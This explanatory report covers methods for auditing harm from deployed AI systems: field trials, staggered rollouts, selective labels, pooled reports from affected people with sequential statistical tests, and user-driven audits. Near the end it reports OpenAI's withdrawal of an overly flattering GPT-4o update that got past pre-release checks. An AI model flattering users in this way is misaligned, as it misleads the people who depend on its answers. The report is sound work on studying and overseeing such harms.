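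The paper's abstract states that the assistance "was safe", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but 33 events are too few to reveal a modest increase. The researchers warn that finding no difference does not establish equal safety, and they cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that the tool did not cause a large rise in short-term treatment failures at Penda.

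Officers with and without the tool also worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned. A configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Such mixing makes the groups more alike, so it can hide harm as well as benefit.

The Michigan and Kenyan studies show why an auditor should measure accuracy and harm separately. In Michigan, researchers documented thousands of wrong predictions without measuring their effect on patients. In Kenya, an expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 outputs behind red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, yet the trial detected no harm to patients. Both results are also specific to the software versions studied, and the Kenyan trial's model, GPT-4o, was already old when the trial appeared in June 2026.

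Auditors can rarely run a randomised trial once a system is in general use, because the deployer would have to withdraw it from some people at random. Even when researchers help to introduce a system, they may not evaluate its effects rigorously. Wilder and Zhou (2025) complain in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that their field often treats deployment as the end of a project and does not always reward such evaluation.

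### Staggered rollout

Many organisations introduce software in some offices before others, which gives an auditor a comparison group without an experiment. Suppose a welfare agency gives a fraud detection tool to half its offices. An auditor then reviews a sample of cases to find how many recipients wrongly lost their benefits in the year before the agency introduced the tool and the year after.

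| Offices | Wrongful stops before | Wrongful stops after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Without the tool | 4% | 5.5% | 1.5 points |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

estimated effect = (6 − 4) − (5.5 − 4) = 0.5 percentage points

Wrongful stops rose by 2 percentage points in offices where staff had the tool, but something else, perhaps a new eligibility rule, raised them by 1.5 points everywhere. If the offices with the tool serve 10,000 people, 600 of them wrongly lost their benefits, compared with an expected 550 without the tool. The tool therefore added about 50 wrongful stops, not the full increase of 200.

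This estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that wrongful stops would have changed by the same amount in both groups of offices if neither had received the tool. The groups do not have to start at the same level. An auditor can't check the assumption directly, because it concerns something that didn't happen, but can check whether wrongful stops changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years. Suppose that managers gave the tool first to the offices with the fastest-growing caseloads, where wrongful stops would have risen by 2.5 points even without it. The tool would then have reduced wrongful stops, even though the estimate shows an increase.

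The strength of the evidence also depends on sample size. With 10,000 people in each group in each year, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 0.43 points, so a result of 0.5 would be weak evidence. With 100,000 in each, chance would typically move it by about 0.14 points. The real uncertainty would be larger in both cases, because people at the same office share staff and local practices.

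Even a precise estimate would not identify the 50 people. If the tool prevented no wrongful stops, each of the 600 has about a 1 in 12 chance of being someone who would otherwise have kept their benefits. If it prevented 100 and caused 150, the net figure is still 50, but the tool harmed 150 people. A family seeking redress therefore needs evidence about its own case, such as a log showing that the caseworker acted on the score.

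*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this design on real data. In October 2023, the petition website Change.org fully launched an AI tool for drafting petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada, 11 weeks before launching it in Australia. Petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends before the October launch.

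With access to the tool, the typical petition became about 54 words (49%) longer, and independent raters judged the writing better and more persuasive. An audit of the text alone would have counted this as a success, but petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may have made no difference or made a comment somewhat less likely.

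An organisation that randomises the order of its rollout is running a kind of randomised trial called a stepped-wedge trial. Critical Care Reviews describes a 2025 example that tested electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards. Every ward eventually gets the system, so the design is easier to propose to managers who already plan a full rollout.

### Thresholds, test cases and before-and-after comparisons

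Some systems treat people differently on either side of a cutoff. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients for extra help if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. Patients just above and just below that cutoff are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in their later health would probably be due to the referral. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, requires exact scores, the cutoff, outcomes on both sides, and enough people near the cutoff.

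Raji and colleagues point out that this design reveals the effect only at the threshold, so the hospital's comparison would show little about the sickest patients, whose scores were far above it. The comparison would also measure the effect of the referral, not of the whole system, so it could not detect a harm that fell equally on everyone with a score. The design fails if staff can move favoured cases over the threshold or if another programme uses the same one.

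An auditor without records can send a live system matched test cases, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Outside researchers have used this approach on Facebook's delivery of adverts, among other systems. If the outputs differ consistently over many pairs, the trait that was varied must be the cause, because the auditor kept everything else the same.

This is a true experiment on the software, and in that respect is stronger than a staggered rollout. It ranks lower here because it tests only the system's output. It also compares the system's treatment of a woman with how the same system would have treated a man, not with how a recruiter without the system would have treated her. The results can mislead if the invented cases are unlike real ones, or if the system produces unequal results through traits that the auditor held constant, such as a gap in employment.

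Before-and-after comparison is the weakest design and needs the least data, often only the deployer's own totals. In the welfare example, it would give an effect of 2 points, four times the better estimate, because it would include the effects of everything else that changed that year. A longer record lets the auditor account for existing trends. If the rate of wrongful stops had already been rising by 1.5 points a year, the auditor could extend that trend to 5.5% and attribute only the remaining 0.5 points to the tool. This version, called an interrupted time series, still can't separate the tool's effect from that of a new rule introduced in the same month.

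### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these designs except matched test cases need data on people's outcomes, and sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from observing those outcomes. A court can learn whether a defendant will miss a hearing only by releasing them. This is called the selective labels problem. It also affects lending, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

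Suppose that judges with a risk score release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those released (15%) miss their hearing. If they had released all 1,000, the rate would have been between 9% and 49%, depending on how many of the 400 people in jail would have missed a hearing. Those 400 matter most for a harm audit because they include anyone jailed needlessly. The records don't show how many people that is, and it could be anywhere from 0 to 400.

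One solution is to assume that released and jailed defendants with the same recorded history would behave alike, but a judge may have seen something in court that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data can then support only a range of answers, unless the analyst adds an assumption of that kind.

Another solution uses differences between decision-makers. If courts assign similar cases to a strict judge and a lenient one, the behavior of the extra people the lenient judge releases shows how some of those jailed by the strict judge would have behaved if released. The method leaves out anyone both judges would jail.

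Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and clinicians' judgments of what would have happened for the rest. These judgments are imperfect, so an auditor should report them separately from observed outcomes.

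In the welfare example, the auditor looked for wrongful stops by reviewing a sample of all cases. Counting successful appeals would have taken less work, but it would have missed everyone who did not appeal, and the tool may affect how many people appeal.

### Predictions that change the data

A prediction can also produce the evidence that later seems to confirm it. For example, two districts might have the same amount of crime, but police software uses old records to rate district A as riskier, so it sends three patrols there and one to district B. If each patrol makes 20 arrests a month, the new records show 60 arrests in A and 20 in B. An auditor who compares the forecast with the arrests will find it accurate, and a model trained on the new records will again send most patrols to A. To test the forecast, the auditor needs a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where officers go, such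 as a survey of victims.

The same thing may have happened with the newer version of Epic's sepsis model. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and the patient had signs of organ damage. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the patient could then count as a case the model had correctly predicted. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They think the effect was limited because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and because staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. Running both versions without showing staff the alerts would have been a better test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

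Feedback can also make a useful system look bad. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which models trained on old data overestimate people's risk after an organisation introduces measures that reduce it.

A lender that trains its next model only on the people its last model accepted has both problems, because the model determines both who borrows and who appears in the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this case. The most reliable remedy is to hide the software's predictions for a random group of people. Penda did this when it ran AI Consult silently for half of its clinicians, but hiding predictions is much harder to justify where seeing one might save a life.

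### Harm from staff and software together

A risk score harms someone only through a decision that follows from it. Raji and colleagues therefore recommend separating the system's effect on decisions from the decisions' effect on people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which judges saw a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. The trial found few notable differences in outcomes, apparently because the score seldom changed the judges' decisions. A court whose judges followed the same score closely could get a very different result.

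At Penda, clinicians at first left red warnings unresolved almost as often as they would have without seeing them. Managers then coached them and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Korom and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of the software and a management campaign. In the later trial, which added no incentives, Agweyu and colleagues found that officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the red-alert cases reviewed, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The expert panel considered 71.6% of these choices unjustified, so the tool's modest results may be due as much to how officers used it as to the quality of its advice.

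When staff and software cause harm together, an auditor often cannot divide it into a human share and a software share. Suppose that half of the welfare offices using the tool have light caseloads, and staff there check every flag and catch the mistakes. In the other half, overworked staff accept the flags, and the tool raises the rate of wrongful stops by 1 percentage point. The average effect across all the offices is 0.5 points. The provider can blame the caseloads and the agency can blame the tool, and both would be right, because removing either one would have prevented the harm. An auditor who reports the effect separately for busy and quiet offices gives a regulator more useful information than one who reports only the average.

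### Slow harms and harms to everyone

Comparison groups don't last. Corpus and colleagues had 11 weeks to study Change.org's AI writing tool before Australia, their comparison group, received it too. In that time, petitions written with access to the tool became 23% more similar to one another on the researchers' measure. No individual petitioner could notice or report harm from this. If the similarity is harmful, it harms the platform as a whole, perhaps because readers tire of petitions that sound alike, and 11 weeks may be too short to detect that. Australians could also use other AI tools throughout, so the study measured the effect of a built-in tool, not of AI writing in general.

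The follow-up at Penda was even shorter, at 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues note that long reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills, an effect their trial could not have detected. A clinician who had stopped practising a difficult diagnosis might harm patients years later, during a power cut or at another clinic.

Harms that build up over time can also bias standard difference-in-differences estimates when a system is rolled out in stages, because these estimates partly use early adopters as the comparison for later ones. If outcomes for early adopters are still getting worse, the harm to later adopters looks smaller than it is. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used a different comparison to study open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. It predicted how each project would have developed without Cursor and compared the actual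 code with that prediction. It found faster work at first but more complex code in the long run.

For a general-purpose chatbot, there may be no unexposed group left to compare with users. The remaining non-users differ from users in age, work and attitudes, and they still read what chatbots write and compete with people who use them. A provider can randomly give some users a different version, such as one that flatters them less, and measure whether they become less dependent on it. This experiment shows the effect of flattery but not the effect of having chatbots at all. To study that overall effect, auditors mostly have to compare people before and after chatbots were introduced, which is possible only if someone recorded how people were doing beforehand.

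## Gathering and counting reports from affected people

Affected people can report what happened to them even where an auditor has no comparison group and no access to a system's records. A single report rarely proves much. Someone refused a loan, for example, cannot tell whether the bank treats similar people the same way, and the bank can dismiss the complaint as an isolated mistake. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to pool many reports about one system. Jessica Dai of the University of California, Berkeley, is lead author on the four papers that develop and test the main proposal, so most of the evidence for it comes from people who favour it.

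### Reports, aggregation and action

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standing channel through which affected people report bad experiences with one system. Whoever sets it up has to define the evaluated system, such as a chatbot or a loan algorithm, the affected population, meaning everyone who may report, and the administrator, the organisation that collects and interprets the reports. The affected population can include people who never use the system, such as the relatives of chatbot users.

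The channel then works in three steps:

1. Members of the affected population report specific experiences.
2. The administrator pools the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. If the pooled reports meet a condition, the administrator acts.

In one of the paper's examples, a charity collects reports from people who applied to a bank for a loan and suspect discrimination. Each person gives their demographic details. If the reports, taken together, show that the bank disproportionately refuses Black applicants with sound finances, the charity gathers evidence for a lawsuit.

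Who runs a reporting system largely determines what action can follow from the reports. A provider such as OpenAI could withdraw a faulty version of ChatGPT the same day, but it could also keep the reports to itself. A hospital that buys software can change how its staff use it and complain to the vendor. A charity or a regulator can publish the results or go to court, but it knows little about the system beyond what people report. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI when they revised their paper in June 2026.

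### Channels that handle one case at a time

Most existing channels lack the second step. An appeal may correct one person's outcome but leave in place the rule that produced it. Companies with bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws, but usually fix each flaw separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found troubling trends in the same database. The data could support a judgement about a whole company, but the bureau designed the process to settle individual complaints.

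Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by topic, so it can reveal uses that nobody expected. But it draws on conversations in general, not on those that users have flagged as harmful.

Incident databases cover many systems at once. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mainly on news stories. One entry, for example, records that police in New Orleans used face recognition software despite a ban, but it does not include how often the software misidentifies people.

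Counting entries in an incident database can mislead. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that the count rises if systems become more harmful, but also if more people use them or journalists take more interest. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they estimated how many instances of harm each entry described, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 entries concerned individuals and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the increase came from the other three, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company can therefore multiply the estimated total by publishing a figure, even if its chatbot's behavior hasn't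 changed.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no verdict when there is too little evidence for either. They also note that laws on reporting AI incidents remain narrow. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few leading developers.

### The vaccine system as a model

Designers of systems for reporting AI harm use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) as their working model, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run jointly. VAERS covers health problems that follow a vaccination. Patients may report these problems, and manufacturers and health professionals must. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says any adverse event reporting system must specify which events to report, what information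 to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results.

According to the VAERS data guide (2025), the agencies monitor the reports for any vaccine or batch with more problems than expected. If they find one, they investigate the vaccine and the side effect. The system therefore includes all three steps that Dai, Raji and colleagues describe.

CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that VAERS reports alone cannot show whether a vaccine caused a problem. They usually cannot show how common the problem is either, because the agency seldom knows how many people received the vaccine, though it did for COVID-19 vaccines. Surges in reporting can also hide the patterns analysts are looking for.

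Analysts often compensate for the missing totals by checking whether a condition makes up a larger share of the reports about one vaccine than of those about others. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which covers 21 years of VAERS data, accepted a result only if four versions of this comparison agreed. It still cautions that many cases go unreported and that publicity prompts people to report. Since May 2025, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports on the same patient, so an analyst who counts every report will count some patients twice.

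The system has nevertheless found real side effects. In early 2021, doctors described cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later used VAERS and other records to show that the risk was concentrated in young men.

AI systems are harder than vaccines to monitor through reports from affected people. A doctor can confirm that a patient has myocarditis, but a rejected borrower usually cannot check whether the rejection was wrong. Medicine also has an established way to follow up a warning, which is to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. The equivalent comparison for an AI system is often difficult to arrange, as in the sepsis and welfare examples.

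### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for the case in which a system may harm some groups more than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users:

over-representation = share of reports ÷ share of users

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank and 2,000 of them (20%) belong to one group. The administrator receives 500 reports, of which 175 (35%) come from that group. The group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 (0.35 ÷ 0.20).

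That figure does not yet show that the bank harms the group more, because its members may simply be readier to complain. To separate the two explanations, the researchers split the rate at which people report into two parts:

reporting rate = rate of harm × reports per harmed person

The last term counts every report, including mistaken ones from people who suffered no harm. In the example, the group's reporting rate is 175 ÷ 2,000, or 8.75%, and the rate for all applicants is 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.75 again, so over-representation is the ratio of the two reporting rates. Writing out both rates in full and dividing them gives:

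over-representation = relative risk × over-reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Over-reporting is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the average number. If the group's over-representation is at least β and its over-reporting is at most b, then:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

If members of the group over-report by a factor of at most 1.25, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average. If they may over-report by a factor of 2, the bound falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that the group is at higher risk, because the bank may be harming its members less often than other people. The reports contain no information about this factor, b, so an administrator who wants to claim that a group suffers more harm has to defend a value of b on other grounds.

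The bound protects against false accusations, but the test can still miss harm. If a group has twice the average risk and its members report half as readily as average, its over-representation is exactly 1 and the test finds nothing. The test also cannot detect a harm that falls equally on everyone. Harm to large groups is hard to detect too, since a group that makes up 60% of users cannot be over-represented by a factor of more than 1.67, even if it files every report.

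With stronger assumptions, an administrator can estimate how many people in a group were harmed. Suppose that unharmed members of the group report at the same 5% rate as users overall, and that harmed members report at 10%. If 7.5% of the group reports, then half of its members were harmed. But if harmed members report at 25%, the same 7.5% means that only one in eight was harmed. The estimate depends so heavily on these reporting rates that it is useful mainly as a rough check.

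### Testing after every report

To raise the alarm as early as possible, an administrator has to check the figures whenever a report arrives. But false alarms accumulate when ordinary significance tests are repeated, as in the pymetrics analysis, so an administrator who tests after every report will eventually see a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues solve this with a method that resembles betting. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, report by report, that the group is over-represented by more than β. For a group with 20% of users and a β of 1.75, the break-even share of reports is 35%. With one possible size of bet, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.325 and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.825. If the group really files 35% of reports, these cancel out on average:

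0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1

If the group files less than that, the stake tends to shrink. In that case, Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, guarantees that the stake has at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 10, however many reports come in. An administrator who waits for a stake of 10 before raising an alarm therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to 10% for the whole life of the system. To test 29 groups at once with the same overall risk, the administrator waits for a stake of 290. The real test also adjusts the size of the bet based on earlier reports.

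The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones that count each group's reports. One has an equally strict guarantee but is usually slower. The other relies on an approximation for large samples, so it is faster but its guarantee is weaker.

### What the test found in vaccine and mortgage data

The researchers first replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it flagged the same groups after 80 and 302 reports, respectively. The approximate method flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February.

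These were the right groups, and the researchers cautiously suggest that the test might have found them with less data than doctors used. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would have had to suspect it first, perhaps because of doctors' case reports, before the test could have shown who was at risk. The test also compares vaccinated groups with one another, so if young men were more prone to myocarditis for some other reason, they would have stood out even if the vaccine were harmless.

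The second dataset came from US mortgage applications in 2019. The Markup, a news organisation, had already found racial disparities in approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used records from three large lenders and defined the harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

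Nobody had filed reports about these loans, so the researchers simulated reports under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain. The table shows the betting method's results over 100 random orderings. Each cell gives the average number of reports before the first alarm, then the true relative risk of the flagged group.

| β | Applicants with healthy finances report most | Everyone rejected reports | Applicants with poor finances report most |
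|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups did face a much higher risk, even when most complaints came from people whom the lender had reason to refuse. But in the first column, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 required about 26 times as many reports, and one of the 100 runs had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. An administrator who receives a few hundred complaints a year could use only a low β. At 1.2, the bound proves a higher risk only if the group over-reports by a factor of less than 1.2.

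That assumption failed in the simulation when applicants with poor finances reported most, and one group over-reported by a factor of 2.7. With β at 1.6, the bound for such a group is only 0.59. The betting method still flagged groups at high risk, but the approximate method flagged groups whose average relative risk was 1.05, barely above normal. An administrator who acted on the approximate method's flags would have accused the lenders of harming people they treated much like everyone else.

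### Doctors' comments on AI scribes

The best example of reports about a real AI system comes from a large US hospital system. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors using Abridge's scribe could type comments about each note in the app. The hospital system was the customer, so this was a second-party channel.

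Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments. They left written comments on 467 of these, or 0.9%. The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 that were unrelated to safety. Of the remaining 390 comments, 72 (18.5%) concerned medication errors, such as wrong drug names, wrong doses or missing instructions for reducing a dose gradually. In other comments, doctors reported that the scribe had invented diagnoses, attributed one person's words to another or left out discussions of surgical risks.

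These comments gave the hospital specific errors to warn doctors about and raise with the vendor, but they did not show how often the scribe makes such errors. Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Missing details about sleep disorders made up 17.2% of the safety comments, apparently because of a single sleep specialist, so that share isn't evidence that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. The sleep topic remained even when the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments.

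The other 415 doctors reported nothing, which is just as hard to interpret. They may have seen no errors, or corrected errors without reporting them. In a separate survey covering several vendors' scribes, some doctors praised the accuracy of the notes while others complained of invented findings and extensive editing. Dai, Huang and colleagues therefore describe their results as signs that safety problems exist and make no claim about the degree of risk. Neither source shows whether an error reached a patient. Only doctors could report through this channel, although patients bear the consequences of a wrong dose.

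### Complaints that people pool for themselves

Users have also audited systems without any official channel, by comparing experiences on social media. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets from four such cases.

| Case | People who posted | Complaint | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter image cropping (2020) | 10,160 | Previews favoured lighter-skinned faces | Twitter apologised and later stopped using the algorithm |
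| ImageNet Roulette (2019) | 2,286 | An art project's software gave people offensive labels | The ImageNet dataset's maintainers removed about 600,000 images |
| Apple Card (2019) | 1,687 | Husbands received higher credit limits than their wives | A New York regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |
| Portrait AI (2020) | 1,226 | An app redrew people of colour as White | The developer apologised and promised a fix |

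In every case, most participants posted only once, but the content of the posts differed between cases. Evidence made up 72.5% of the tweets about Portrait AI and 52% of those about ImageNet Roulette. People often ran pictures of themselves through the software and shared the results, and many Portrait AI users did so without meaning to audit anything. In the Twitter case, only about 10% of the tweets supplied evidence, while 69% were mainly emotional reactions. In the Apple Card case, fewer than 4% described people's own experience of the card or offered other evidence, while 85% spread news or links. Li and colleagues argue that the outrage and repetition were useful because they attracted journalists and put pressure on the companies. That is plausible, but the researchers chose prominent cases, so the study cannot show how often such complaints succeed.

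The Apple Card case shows the danger of judging a system by the number of complaints. It began when a well-known programmer, David Heinemeier Hansson, tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Many others then described similar experiences, but couples with equal limits had little reason to post. The tweets could justify an investigation, but they could not settle the dispute because they didn't show how the bank had treated everyone else. The regulator took about a year and a half to reach its finding, and some critics still consider its methods inadequate.

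Researchers can analyse such posts more systematically. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, collected 137,154 posts that 89,346 people made on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to identify recurring topics and tracked each topic's share of the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about emotional attachment to it both began to rise in May 2024, when OpenAI released the model GPT-4o. Only 364 posts concerned both topics, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, so the two trends were largely separate.

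The researchers then checked when someone monitoring the forum could have noticed. They used a sequential test like the one for loan reports, but compared each topic's frequency with its past frequency instead of with a group's share of users. The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to the same model.

That date is a best case, because the researchers chose to test therapy knowing that it had become important. The result also depended on how well the software had defined the topic. When the software used the definitions it had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert.

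More posts about therapy also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. About 20% of posts about therapy described a positive impact from ChatGPT, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A topic's share can also rise because people post less about other things, and posts about basic use of ChatGPT did become rarer as people grew familiar with it. Reddit users are younger, more often male and more educated than the general population. Dai, Garcia and colleagues therefore make no formal claim that GPT-4o caused the change, and they do not estimate how common emotional use is.

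The reports do show that a small share of use can matter a great deal to the people involved. OpenAI's researchers had classified about 2% of ChatGPT messages as concerning companionship or social and emotional issues. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional use. An auditor who looked only at how often people used ChatGPT in this way would have underestimated how strongly they felt about losing GPT-4o.

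### Objections and the designers' replies

People cannot report a system if they do not know that it judged them. New York City's complaint line for hiring software, for example, depends on applicants learning that software assessed them, but a rejected applicant may receive only a standard refusal. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a tool for reporting flaws, found that even AI researchers were often unaware of their reporting options. The tool's developers compiled a list of 15 places to report.

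Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest putting a report button in the product or inviting reports after each use. This would work well for a chatbot. A lender or an employer, however, would have to disclose the software's role to everyone it assessed, which it is unlikely to do voluntarily if it has something to hide.

The bound addresses unequal willingness to report only if the administrator can justify a value of b. The designers propose checking a sample of reports and using statistical methods that estimate under-reporting, such as those developed for residents' reports to city governments. The administrator could also estimate b independently by asking randomly chosen users whether they had a bad experience and whether they reported it, but this requires a list of users, which outsiders rarely have.

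Willingness to report can also change while reports are being collected. If the news covers a risk to young men, more young men will report, and their share of the reports will rise even if the risk hasn't changed. The designers consider publishing interim results to encourage people to take part, but this could also change who reports. They list such feedback loops as an open question.

Coordinated false reports are a serious threat because a small number can change the result. If a group makes up 20% of users and has filed 100 of 500 reports, 116 invented reports would raise its share above 35%. The guarantee against false alarms doesn't help here, because it covers only alarms that arise by chance. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge the risk and compare it with "review bombing", in which crowds flood a product with bad reviews, but they reply that designers can shape people's incentives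 and that only a working system will show how serious the problem is. Asking for an application number or a chat transcript would make fraud harder, but it would also discourage some honest reports.

Not knowing the total number of users is less of an obstacle than VAERS might suggest, because the test for group differences needs only each group's share of users. Dai, Gradu and colleagues say an administrator can estimate these shares by standard methods. They did so for vaccinated people by multiplying the share in each age band by the share of each sex. Errors in the shares affect the result. If the group in the bank example made up 25% of applicants instead of 20%, its over-representation would fall from 1.75 to 1.4. With b at 1.25, the bound would fall from 1.4 to 1.12. For a general-purpose chatbot, probably only the provider has even a rough idea of who the users are.

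The designers' answer to the last objection, that the administrator or the provider may ignore the result, is their weakest. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports from people who regretted watching certain YouTube videos. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that people in non-English-speaking countries fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Independent projects also tend to run out of money, and UberCheats, a tool that checked drivers' pay, no longer exists.

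Dai, Raji and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee a response. They recommend deciding at the start who will run the channel and what action each result will trigger. If the administrator publishes this commitment, others can more easily notice when it fails to act, but the design does not require the administrator to publish it or the provider to change the system.

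## Finding harms that nobody predicted

An auditor who calculates an impact ratio or runs a trial has already decided which harm to measure. Auditors leave other harms out of their plans for several reasons, and the reason a harm was left out affects where to look for it.

### Why audit plans miss harms

Sometimes an audit plan omits the people who are harmed. Starbucks used software to set shifts based on how many customers it expected. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that employees' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Checking the forecasts against actual customer numbers would not have revealed this harm, because it fell on staff who needed predictable hours and pay.

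People also find new uses for a system after auditors have written their plan. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that many people were asking ChatGPT for advice on intimate matters, which had been less common a year earlier. An audit plan based on the previous year's use would have given such advice little attention.

Other harms arise where one system affects another. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. Hoffmann cites an evaluation which found that the number of dispatches doubled to about 70 a day over the next six years. Officers then responded more slowly to 911 calls and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. The callers may never have heard of ShotSpotter, and an auditor who tested only how well it recognises gunshots would not have found these effects. Similarly, no single employer could see the repeated rejections in the pymetrics data.

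Some harms build up slowly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who asked Claude to write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them word for word. Any one message would look like ordinary help with writing. But some users who had sent messages the chatbot drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

A safeguard can also cause harm. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect harmful conversations so that the company can block them or act against the user. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application, possibly because these documents contain personal details, which also appear in attempts to track someone. A wrong flag harms a job seeker only if the company acts on it, but an auditor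 who counted only the abuse the classifiers caught would miss these errors.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering, or sycophantic, version of GPT-4o in a case that involved both a new use of the model and several changes that caused trouble together. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by rating its responses and adjusting the model to make highly rated responses more likely. For this update, it added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they weakened the main source of ratings, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

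OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Votes, preferences between responses and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
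| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

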